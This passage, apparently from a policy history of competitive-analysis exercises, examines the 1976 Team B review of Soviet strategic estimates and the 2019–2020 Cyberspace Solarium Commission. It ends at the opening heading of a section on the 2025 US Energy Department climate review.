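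Policymakers sometimes pressured the estimators directly. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted Congress to fund a missile defence system. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the Soviet SS-9 missile carried, or soon would carry, several warheads that could each hit a different target. The estimators refused to endorse this claim, although CIA director Richard Helms made them add some compromise wording. The Soviet Union never deployed the SS-9 with such warheads. The estimators had forecast too few missiles in the 1960s but had rightly resisted pressure to overstate the SS-9 threat, so each side in the later dispute could cite the episode that supported its case.

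In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist long associated with RAND, made the critics' case in *Foreign Policy*. He compared a decade of official forecasts with the missiles the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that even the high forecasts had usually been too low. According to Pulcini, the article set off a broad debate among intelligence officials. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who was about to take over the Defense Intelligence Agency, formally asked the administration to deal with the estimates' shortcomings.

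The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took up the complaint. Its members, prominent people from outside government, advised the president on the quality of intelligence. They included Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb. In August 1975 the board's chairman, retired Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. Henry Kissinger told Ford the same day that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", but agreed that the estimates could be better, according to the State Department's guide to the documents, *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

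William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the heads of the intelligence agencies. He persuaded Ford that work on the 1975 estimate was too far along for outsiders to join, and suggested that the board examine the finished estimate first. In a letter to Anderson, released with the CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), he called the board's statements "so sweeping" that he had asked his experts to answer them point by point, and he worried that the statements would mislead the President.

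The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too and renewed its request in April 1976. By then George H.W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination with support from opponents of détente. Pulcini believes this challenge is why Ford gave in. On 26 May Bush approved the draft rules with the note "Let her fly!! OK."

### Three panels under one set of rules

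Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out twelve ground rules, although the draft came from Bush's own deputy, George Carver. Bush would choose the members of each B Team in consultation with a committee of the board. Members had to be experts in their subject who were not working on the estimate, and could come from inside or outside the government. Each B Team would see all the information available to the A Team and finish its draft at the same time.

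The two sides would then read each other's drafts, meet, revise their work if they wished, and comment in writing on the result. The meetings were meant to make both sides defend their use of evidence before people who knew the technical details equally well, and Cherne insisted that they should not aim at compromise. Bush would still issue the official estimate, while the rival papers and comments would go to selected readers in a separate volume. Finally, a panel of senior officials who used the estimates would review the experiment.

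These rules sensibly gave everyone the same evidence and kept the official estimate from becoming a negotiated text. But they did not require any B Team to include a range of opinion, and the board that had spent two years criticising the estimates took an active part in choosing the members.

The panel on missile accuracy asked how close Soviet warheads would land to their targets. This mattered because the United States kept its Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos that only a very accurate warhead could destroy. According to minutes released as the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Roland Herbst told a joint meeting on 9 September that the panel thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed. He admitted that the panel had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the most important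 missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, so it had to infer part of its answer.

Another panel looked at whether Soviet defences could stop bombers flying at low altitude. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake told the same meeting that the B-52 and the planned B-1 would have great difficulty getting through. Drake thought perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the force would survive. They acknowledged weaknesses in their case: analysts had found only a few defence posts, and Soviet exercises emphasised low-flying aircraft less than the panel would have expected. They also had more data than they could evaluate in the time they had.

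Pipes's panel on strategic objectives had the broadest question and the least varied membership. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organisers deliberately chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. One member, Graham, had retired and was now helping to judge estimates he had attacked while in office. The advisers included Paul Nitze, whom Solarium's planners had once listed for Task Force A, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Thomas Wolfe of RAND was a respected scholar of the Soviet military, and Major General Jasper Welch was a serving air force officer, so not everyone on the panel was an outsider or a polemicist.

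The panel's task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested and, if so, to explain where the estimates were wrong. At the first meeting, on 18 August, Pipes remarked that the board had not set the panel's mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. Those present agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief".

Eisenhower had also asked for advocates, but he heard from three, while Bush heard from only one. The analysts on the other side had to write a balanced estimate that covered many more subjects and included several agencies' views. No panel had the job of arguing that the estimates overstated the Soviet threat.

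The objectives panel also worked quickly. Its members had at most twelve weeks, and many worked only a day or two a week. They warned in their report that haste had left flaws in it.

### Inferring what Moscow wanted

The panel started from a real weakness in the estimates. Satellites and listening posts gave US intelligence good evidence about Soviet weapons but very little about what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. The panel called the evidence about weapons "hard" data and accused the estimators of neglecting "soft" data, such as military journals, party speeches and Russian history. In its view, the estimators filled the gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place.

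Most American officials thought nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so they saw deterring a nuclear attack as the only sensible use for nuclear weapons. According to the panel's report, the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would stop building once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. The panel argued instead that Soviet doctrine treated war as a continuation of politics and nuclear weapons as another way to pursue political goals.

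From this starting point, the panel looked at Soviet programmes together: new missiles, civil defence, protected command posts, air defences and work on anti-satellite weapons. Each might look modest or defensive on its own, but the panel thought they all served one purpose, to let the Soviet Union fight a nuclear war and come out ahead. It saw this aim as part of a lasting Soviet commitment to worldwide dominance. It regarded détente and arms control talks as Soviet ways of competing with the United States, and thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

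The panel reasonably looked at the whole pattern, but then used its conclusion to interpret evidence that might have counted against that conclusion. For example, it attributed Soviet leaders' frequent caution mainly to their judgement that the balance of power did not yet favour them, and expected them to grow bolder as the balance shifted. On that reading, both caution and aggression supported the theory. The panel did not say what Soviet behaviour would have proved the theory wrong.

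The minutes show that Team B's members didn't always agree. On 8 September Graham argued that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a side benefit. John Vogt, a retired air force general, thought Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend territory. These are quite different threats and call for different responses. The final summary includes both ideas but doesn't present them as competing explanations that the evidence might decide between.

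In the same meeting, the members discussed whether Soviet submarines could fire missiles on a low, fast path that would cut warning time. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviet Union tended to conceal important capabilities. Welch replied that it had little to gain by doing so in this case. Graham warned against making intelligence analysts prove a negative, and thought the agencies could reasonably expect to detect any Soviet tests. A more varied panel might have argued in this way about its main thesis.

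### What later evidence showed

The panel projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number by then. Vogt had told his colleagues that the Backfire was clearly a strategic weapon, meaning one for use against the United States itself. It could have reached parts of the United States on a one-way mission or with refuelling, but Soviet commanders assigned it mainly to possible attacks on ships and on targets in Europe and Asia.

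The panel treated the lack of evidence for new Soviet anti-submarine systems as a possible sign of danger. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US nuclear force to destroy because the Soviet Union could not reliably find them. The panel found no evidence of a deployed system that could track them without using sound, but it thought this was hard to explain given the amount of Soviet research, and suggested that some systems might already be in service. The Soviet Navy did fit wake-sensing equipment to some submarines, but no evidence since then suggests that it could track the American missile fleet across the open ocean.

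The accuracy panel's judgement also fared poorly in at least one important case. In the mid-1980s the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than it had thought, which counted against the official estimates of the intervening years too. No war ever tested the air-defence panel's forecast about bombers.

Military spending is the most revealing case because both sides missed the same change. In May 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. According to the State Department, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Ford this meant that Washington had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency, but that it made "no difference in their force strength". Pipes's panel took the high spending as evidence of determination and dismissed the idea that the economy would hold the military back.

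In 1983 the CIA told Congress that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed in about 1976, from 4 or 5 per cent a year to roughly 2 per cent, and that weapons purchases had barely grown. The slowdown began around the time the panel was writing, but the CIA took years to notice it. Economists still dispute how large the Soviet military burden was, but spending did not accelerate as the panel had feared.

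Soviet intentions are harder to check. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. They found that Soviet commanders had prepared to fight a nuclear war and hadn't adopted the American theory of mutual assured destruction, under which each side stays safe because neither can survive the other's retaliation. They also found that Soviet leaders understood how catastrophic such a war would be, and that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. The interviewees were speaking from memory and had reputations to protect, but their accounts suggest that the panel was right about the difference in doctrine and wrong to conclude that Soviet leaders thought they might be able to win.

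The official estimates were also wrong at times. In 1964 the estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but it passed that number around the end of the decade. An internal review by the Intelligence Community Staff, released as the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), concluded that mirror-imaging was partly responsible. Soviet writings available at the time showed that Moscow had considered a doctrine of assured destruction and dropped it in the mid-1960s. If analysts had studied those writings more closely, they would have been more likely to expect the Soviet Union to want more missiles than the United States had.

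By 1976, though, the estimates had started to be too gloomy, and the board and its panel were pushing to make them gloomier. A CIA study in 1989 found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. Wohlstetter had been right about the 1960s, but the board could infer little from his evidence about the direction of the next error.

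### Technical panels and the objectives panel

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, gives the fullest published comparison of the three panels. Each panel met formally with the government analysts after both sides had written drafts. The committee found "mutual give-and-take" in the technical panels' discussions and said those panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. The meeting on Soviet objectives was more controversial and settled less, although Pipes's panel made some useful technical criticisms.

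The three panels had the same sponsor and worked under the same rules in the same year, so neither the rules nor the political climate alone can explain the difference. The kind of question each panel studied probably mattered, because engineers who disagree about a guidance system can at least agree on what accuracy means and what data would help, while people who disagree about whether a government seeks world domination may not agree on what would count as evidence. Staffing also differed. The organisers had chosen the objectives panel's members for their shared outlook, and the panel might have had a better exchange with the analysts if it had included someone who doubted its thesis.

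The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. A decider watching such a meeting could easily mistake seniority and debating skill for stronger evidence.

A good exchange also did not guarantee a correct answer. The committee praised how the accuracy panel worked, but the CIA's later correction to its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy contradicted the panel. The panel's error did less damage to the method because its claim was specific enough for the CIA to correct.

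The technical panels' exact effect on the 1976 estimate is hard to determine because the committee kept its full report secret. The objectives panel did not reverse the estimate, although some press reports claimed it had. The committee said one newspaper was incorrect to state that the panel had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". The estimates had already been growing more pessimistic before the panel met. Briefing notes for the board in December 1975 describe that year's estimate as gloomier than the previous one.

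The panel had more effect on how analysts wrote. In early 1977 Bush told the board that the estimators should clearly label any judgement that rested on comparing US and Soviet forces, and should explain its basis. According to Pulcini, officials also considered a new approach that would include "soft data" and Soviet grand strategy. Rumsfeld praised the panel's ideas about method, and the National Security Council discussed the estimates' shortcomings in January, during Ford's last weeks in office.

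### How the intelligence agencies and the Senate judged the exercise

In their February 1977 draft, the Intelligence Community Staff's reviewers complained that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". They also thought it far too simple to claim that intelligence agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims. But they called the report a disturbing account of their own agencies' record and agreed with its central complaint, that analysts had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking.

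The reviewers confirmed the panel's charge that analysts often studied each weapons programme in isolation. In several recent estimates, they found reasonable support for only about half of the judgements comparing US and Soviet forces. On anti-submarine warfare, however, they found that the estimators had reached their different conclusion through analysis rather than by assuming that Soviet planners thought like Americans. They also rejected the suggestion that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to help détente, and attributed the poor forecasts of the 1960s to faulty reasoning about Soviet production and competing programmes.

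One senior officer on the staff went further, writing in a reply filed under the same title, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), that he would have signed the panel's report himself. He had written most of the air force dissents that the panel had praised, so he wasn't a neutral reader. But his reply shows that the agencies were not united against Pipes and that some of the panel's views already had defenders inside the official process. He wanted a new study of Soviet grand strategy that would separate what analysts knew from what they thought and what they could only guess.

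Cherne's final step, a review by senior officials who used the estimates, had still not taken place on 12 January 1977, according to the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977). Ford left office eight days later, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, abolished the board. It seems that the review never happened and that the officials whose decisions the experiment was supposed to help never judged it.

The Senate committee reviewed the exercise but did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside reviews of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of them. It objected mainly that the choice of members had "predetermined" the conclusion of the panel on Soviet objectives. It also found that nobody had supervised the panel's procedures closely enough, and that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although Bush and the board had agreed that it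 should write alternatives to parts of the new one.

The committee also criticised the A Team, finding the official estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too short to be useful, partly because senior readers had asked for a narrow format. It said both teams concentrated on weapons and paid too little attention to the rest of world affairs. The committee recommended that future outside panels be broadly representative and that estimates state their assumptions and disagreements. It also wanted a group of senior analysts to take collective responsibility for the estimates, instead of officers who each answered for their own subject. Carter's intelligence director, Stansfield Turner, later set up the National Intelligence Council to coordinate the work.

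Three senators on the subcommittee added separate views, and they disagreed about the exercise's purpose. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called it "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to force bleaker estimates. He was alleging politicisation, which means shaping an analysis, its staffing or its release to serve an already preferred policy. Hart pointed out that the estimates already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA did.

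Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought it natural to choose critics to find out why past estimates had gone wrong. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. This is a good defence of appointing a red team, but it is less convincing for the 1976 exercise, because the board wanted a rival estimate and didn't commission one from anybody who thought the agencies too alarmed.

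Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected that nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right that a one-sided panel can reach a true conclusion. But officials usually have to act on an estimate before they can find out whether it is accurate. At that point, they can check few things besides how the panel chose its members and handled contrary evidence.

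### Leaks and the campaign against détente

The board and Bush had told participants to keep the exercise secret. Accounts reached the press several times anyway, most prominently in the *New York Times* on 26 December 1976, five days after the panel delivered its final report and less than a month before Carter took office. Readers learned of the panel's alarming conclusions but could not examine the evidence or the analysts' replies. In a letter released by the CIA, Bush wrote that it was too early to judge the experiment but that the selective leaks already concerned him deeply.

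The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not establish who was responsible for the leaks. Members of the panel wanted a wider audience for their report. According to the minutes of a meeting on 2 December, Pipes said he would press the board to distribute it as widely as possible and raised the idea of publishing articles that avoided classified information. Wolfowitz feared selective leaks by people who wanted to discredit the panel, and suggested declassifying the section on Soviet objectives, which he said contained no secrets. None of this shows that any member leaked anything, and Wallop complained that the committee had hinted, without evidence, that a member was responsible.

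The leaks, whoever was behind them, put the incoming administration in a difficult position. Carter wanted a new strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and the press was reporting that experts with access to secret evidence thought Moscow was seeking superiority. Hart believed the leaks were part of a longer effort to justify new weapons. According to the online encyclopedia article *Team B*, Bush eventually concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy". His criticism carries some weight because he had approved the experiment himself.

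Several of the panel's members and advisers continued the argument in public. Pipes, Nitze and Van Cleave, a defence specialist at the University of Southern California, joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which began campaigning against détente in November 1976. Its founders had started organising before the panel reported, so it was not simply a product of Team B. In 1977 Nitze testified against Paul Warnke, Carter's choice to run the arms control agency and negotiate with Moscow. The committee later became a leading opponent of the SALT II arms treaty, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979.

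When Reagan became president in 1981, Pipes went to work on Soviet affairs at the White House. Washington Monthly's profile *Reagan's Dr. Strange Love* (1981) said his team had "totally revised" the CIA's estimates. The Senate committee had found otherwise in 1978, but by 1981 the panel's reputation mattered more in politics than its effect on the 1976 estimate.

The panel's contribution to the military build-up of the 1980s is uncertain. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, examined the question. The panel helped opponents of arms control, who could claim that experts had seen the secret evidence and agreed with them. But Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and he was increasing military spending before he lost the 1980 election. Moynihan had noticed in 1978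 that the panel's view was becoming respectable in Washington. He cited Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, who was puzzled by how hard the Soviet Union was working to improve its nuclear forces.

### Pipes and his critics

Pipes (1986) defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B*, an essay for the magazine *Commentary*. He argued that American scientists had gained too much influence over nuclear strategy. In his account, they had decided that deterrence was the only rational purpose of nuclear weapons and had assumed that Soviet leaders must eventually agree. He wrote that Soviet scientists encouraged this mistake at international conferences by telling the Americans what they wanted to hear.

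Pipes's best evidence was that Soviet writings and Soviet weapons seemed consistent with each other. Because censors controlled the Soviet military press, he treated its articles as official opinion, and they discussed how to win a nuclear war rather than how to prevent one. The Soviet Union was also building accurate missiles with multiple warheads, civil defences, air defences and an anti-missile system around Moscow. Much of this made no sense if, as American theory held, each country's safety depended on staying vulnerable to the other. The Intelligence Community Staff's own finding that analysts had misread Soviet doctrine in the 1960s considerably strengthens this part of his case.

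Pipes inferred political intentions from military doctrine, which is weak evidence of them. Officers in most countries write about how to win wars because that is their job, and American planners had also aimed many of their weapons at Soviet forces. A Soviet analyst using Pipes's method could have drawn equally alarming conclusions from American missiles. The Soviet Union had also signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which left nearly all its territory open to retaliation. Pipes cited the defences around Moscow as proof that Soviet leaders rejected mutual vulnerability, but their acceptance of such tight limits is evidence against that.

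Warnke thought the exercise was misconceived from the start. In a passage quoted in *Remembering Team B*, a page on Militarist Monitor, a site critical of the panel, he allowed that outside experts might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities. But he argued it should have been "self-evident" that independent analysis of Soviet objectives could not produce useful results. Warnke, who had fought several of the panel's members over arms control, overstated his case. Analysts can't forecast what a government will build without some idea of what it wants, and Pipes's panel was right that analysts who don't state their assumptions about this openly will make them anyway.

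Other critics focused on the panel's accuracy. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a history of the episode, said of the panel's specific allegations about weapons that "they were all wrong". Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and diplomat, reviewed the declassified record in 2003 and found that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the estimates had proved wrong, and that every error exaggerated the threat. Both critics were right about the Backfire and anti-submarine claims. But their verdicts are too sweeping if applied to the panel's criticism of method, much of which the intelligence agencies' own reviewers accepted.

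In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* reprinted extracts from the panel's report. Its introduction credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and warns, fairly, that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments. However, the editors kept the panel's statement that it tried to be objective but replaced with an ellipsis its disclosure that the organisers had picked its members for their sombre views.

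### Later panels that people compared with Team B

Two later groups reminded many observers of Team B, and Wolfowitz had a part in both. In 1998 he served on a commission under Rumsfeld that Congress had set up after Republicans rejected a reassuring intelligence estimate about missile threats. The commission warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket weeks later, which made the warning look prescient, but the country didn't test an intercontinental missile until 2017. Unlike the narrowly selected Team B, the commission had members from both parties, and they reached their conclusions unanimously. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Wolfowitz was deputy defense secretary, a small Pentagon group under Douglas Feith, the department's policy chief, re-examined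 intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In 2002 it told senior officials that the relationship was much closer than the intelligence agencies believed. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a working partnership. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general judged the group's work legal but inappropriate, partly because its briefings had not made clear how far it disagreed with the agencies.

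## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission: three teams without a single decider

In August 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend a strategy for defending the United States against major cyberattacks. The commission took its name and method from Eisenhower's 1953 exercise. Three teams developed rival strategies and defended them at a joint event, though this time the strategies dealt with a technology that kept changing while the teams studied it. Eisenhower had run the original exercise for his own use, but the new commission had to persuade Congress and the executive branch, neither of which had to follow its advice.

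### Mandate and members

Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, first proposed the commission, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Congress included it in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 and named three approaches for it to assess. The law firm Wiley lists them in *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA* as deterrence, norms-based regimes and active disruption of attacks through persistent engagement.

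These approaches had real supporters who disagreed with one another. *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?* (Rovner, 2020) summarises their positions. Supporters of deterrence thought attackers would continue until they faced serious consequences. Supporters of norms wanted governments to agree on limits to acceptable behaviour. Supporters of persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's term for continuously confronting adversaries in the networks they use, explicitly rejected deterrence because they thought constant contact between rivals was unavoidable in cyberspace.

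Congress also wanted agreement, which fitted badly with a method that depends on disagreement. Nextgov's *Defense bill requires cyber warfare doctrine* (2018) quotes the bill's instruction to "develop a consensus on a strategic approach".

The fullest account of how the commission worked is *Recipe for Success* (2025), a favorable one based on interviews with commissioners and staff. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that houses the commission's successor project, CSC 2.0. The commission had fourteen members: four members of Congress, four executive branch officials, including FBI director Christopher Wray, and six people from outside government. Its chairs were Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin. Gallagher knew the model unusually well because he had written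 the study of Solarium that praised its "productive dissent". Sasse and Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, held the other two congressional seats.

### How the teams tested their cases

The staff formed three task forces, plus a fourth group for subjects that didn't fit any of them, such as election security. Each task force received one approach, though these differed slightly from the approaches in the act. In its final report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) described the assigned approaches as active disruption and cost imposition, denial and defence, and "entanglement" through norms. Entanglement means that states relying on the same networks and trade would hurt themselves by attacking one another.

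The new wording obscured the sharpest dispute. Imposing costs is deterrence by punishment, and strong defences also deter attackers by making success seem unlikely. Two teams were therefore each responsible for a form of deterrence, and one of them was also responsible for persistent engagement, whose supporters thought deterrence didn't work. No team had the job of arguing that the United States should give up on deterring most cyberattacks.

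The task forces spent five months on research, which included more than 300 interviews and meetings. Each then wrote a report with a "theory of victory", an explanation of how its strategy would succeed. Outside red teams criticised these theories and the main recommendations, and the task forces revised them.

On 25 October 2019 the teams defended their strategies at Fort McNair in Washington, the home of the National War College, where the 1953 teams had worked. The organisers presented scenarios in which attackers used cyber operations against an imaginary country and its allies. The targets included political institutions, armed forces, banks and critical infrastructure. Commissioners and red team members asked each task force how its strategy would deal with the crisis. Afterwards the commissioners gave formal feedback on each strategy and its recommendations, and the staff tabulated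 it.

In one respect this was a harder test than Eisenhower's, because the teams had to apply their plans to specific events. But it probably suited some strategies better than others. A crisis shows whether a country can defend itself and hit back, but it is a poor test of norms, because they work mainly by preventing attacks, and nobody sees the attacks that were prevented.

### Three strategies become three layers

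The commission published its report on 11 March 2020, more than six months after the original deadline. Its strategy, "layered cyber deterrence", included something from every team.

| Team's approach | Layer in the final strategy | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and entanglement | Shape behaviour | Diplomacy and joint enforcement with allies |
| Denial and defence | Deny benefits | Fewer vulnerabilities, and plans to restart the economy after an attack |
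| Active disruption and cost imposition | Impose costs | Operations against attackers, with military force available if needed |

Rovner, who had advised the commission, thought it had abandoned its original idea. He called the result a "laundry list" and could not tell what, if anything, the commission had rejected. He also thought the commission contradicted itself by making persistent engagement part of a deterrence strategy, because the military had developed persistent engagement to overcome the weakness of deterrence in cyberspace. In his view, deterrence cannot explain most hostile activity online, such as crime, propaganda and spying.

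The commission answered that different methods suit different levels of conflict. A government can improve its defences, disrupt a hacking group and threaten retaliation for an attack on the power grid all at once. This makes combining the options more reasonable than it was in 1953, when Task Force A wanted to wait for Soviet power to decline and Task Force C wanted to break it up. The commissioners also put denial ahead of punishment, but they wanted to spend more and do more, and without a budget that priority ruled out very little. Rovner contrasts this with the 1953 teams, which had to submit costs with their proposals, although one of them gave no total.

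Hudson objects less to the blending, because NSC 162/2 also looked like an amalgamation of three cases. He considers it anachronistic to fault the commission for differing from the 1953 exercise, given how many purposes historians have since found in it. But the comparison leaves out that officials and the President removed most of Task Force C's programme between July and October 1953. In 2019 the commissioners did the merging themselves while trying to produce a unanimous report. According to FDD, they encouraged open argument, but when they couldn't agree on a subject they asked whether it was worth including, since outside critics could exploit a minority view. On encryption, where privacy conflicts with police access to devices, King and Gallagher admitted that the best they could do was a common statement of principles.

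The commission combined the options and chose mostly among individual proposals. The teams may have improved those proposals, but Congress never received three costed strategies to choose from.

### From 82 recommendations to law

The March 2020 report contained 82 recommendations. The staff had already turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft bills, which members of Congress could introduce with little extra work. Congress put 22 of the commission's provisions into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which it passed on 1 January 2021 over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to the commission. The act created the post of National Cyber Director, the commission's most prominent proposal.

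Congress also asked for yearly reviews of progress, something the 1953 exercise never had. In the latest, Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives percentages for the original 82 recommendations that correspond to these numbers:

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearly or partly implemented | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
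| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Limited progress or serious barriers | 17 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

The share of recommendations in full effect fell from 48 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in October 2025, the first substantial reversal. Later white papers, on subjects such as supply chains and disinformation, had brought the total to 116 recommendations, of which 42 were in full effect.

Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) gave a higher figure, reporting that Congress and the executive branch had adopted 80 per cent of the original recommendations. That matches the 2024 count only if partly and nearly implemented proposals are included. A recommendation counts as "implemented" if Congress passed a law, the President issued an order or someone took other definite action, whether or not cyberattacks became rarer or less harmful as a result. CSC 2.0 also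 campaigns for the recommendations it scores, although it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the setback in 2025.

Ma attributes much of the setback to the second Trump administration's cuts and reorganisations. The State Department's cyber bureau lost its full rating because of cuts to its staff and funding, and it had been without an ambassador since January 2025. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The administration also proposed cutting nearly 17 per cent from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defence agency, which the commission had wanted to strengthen.

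### Lewis's criticism and the legislators' reply

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, criticized the arrangement in *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* (2020). He pointed out that the 1953 debate went to a president who had deep experience of strategy and faced a threat to the country's existence. The commission, he wrote, had neither an attentive president nor such a threat, and it "did not use competing concepts".

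The last of these charges is too strong. The task forces started from different concepts, wrote separate reports and answered questions about them in front of the commissioners. Lewis also says Eisenhower had two teams, when he had three. Lewis's point about the client is better. Eisenhower could hear the cases, settle a dispute between his advisers and order the government to carry out the result, while nobody at Fort McNair could do all three.

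The commission's defenders reply that some of its members could write the proposals into law. Langevin chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and King sat on the corresponding Senate committee, so both could influence the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. One member of the commission's team told FDD that having sitting subcommittee chairmen made the big difference. Two of the legislators, King and Gallagher, came to every meeting. Because executive branch officials also had seats on the commission, agencies could comment while the staff were still drafting, instead of spending months reviewing a finished report.

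The 22 provisions support this reply, but FDD makes the commission look more exceptional than it was. It cites Jordan Tama, a foreign policy scholar who studied 51 national security commissions and found that those created without a crisis generally had about 31 per cent of their recommendations fully adopted. FDD compares this with the 58 per cent that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission achieved within two years, but that figure includes partial implementation. The share fully implemented in 2022 was 30.5 per cent, almost exactly the rate Tama found. It rose well above that by 2024 and then fell back, although Tama may have used a different cut-off date.

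The commission was also somewhat lucky. The pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, and legislators looking for material for the defence bill found the commission's drafts ready to use. None of the explanations for its success in Congress depends much on rival teams, so a commission with the same members and draft bills but only one team might have done as well. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, estimated that 30 per cent of the recommendations came from meetings with industry and other outsiders.

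### What a legislature can and can't choose

Four members of Congress took part in the argument between the teams. The other 531 mostly saw its results as clauses in large bills. They could vote for a cyber director or a new bureau without deciding whether deterrence works, and the commission had good reason not to make them decide, because it needed their votes. One director on the staff said that every recommendation was "created with political compromise in mind". This is a sensible way to get bills passed, but it is close to the opposite of what Eisenhower's teams did when they refused to write a compromise.

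Congress was least willing to act on proposals about itself. The commission wanted each chamber to set up a single committee to oversee cybersecurity, which would have taken power from existing committees. Lewis called the idea noble but hopeless, and in 2025 Ma found that Congress still had no interest in it. Congress also had not revived its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give members technical advice.

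Much of the strategy was also outside Congress's control. Congress can create and fund an office, but the president directs diplomacy, decides how to answer an attack and picks the people who run the office. Lewis warned that international progress would be hard or impossible without presidential leadership. The experience of the State Department's bureau supports his view, because it lost staff and money even though Congress had written it into law. The cyber director's office has had a mixed record. Lewis expected it to struggle for influence. Ma credits it with bringing agencies together, but it still can't make them align their spending.

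A legislature can offer some protection after a review, because it controls the budget. In 2025 a House committee approved cutting the cyber defence agency's budget by only 5 per cent, and both chambers' budget committees rejected cuts to the institute that sets technical security standards. Eisenhower's successors faced no such resistance when they dropped his methods.

Smith and colleagues ask whether Parliament, the Cabinet or the prime minister should give a modern Solarium its authority, and whether several leaders could sponsor one together. The American experience suggests that a legislature can be a good sponsor for a package of laws but a weaker one for a choice between mutually exclusive strategies, especially when the strategy would depend on treaties or military threats that only the executive can make, as several of the AI proposals would.

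## The US Energy Department's climate review of 2025: a team chosen for its dissent

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked four scientists and an economist, all known for doubting mainstream accounts of climate change, to review the evidence on greenhouse gases. The government cited their report when it proposed repealing its main legal basis for regulating those gases. The group's members were picked for their views, as Team B's were. Team B had to meet an opposing team before its report came out, but this group did not, even though one of its members had argued for such a meeting eight years earlier.

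### Koonin's plan for two teams and a commission

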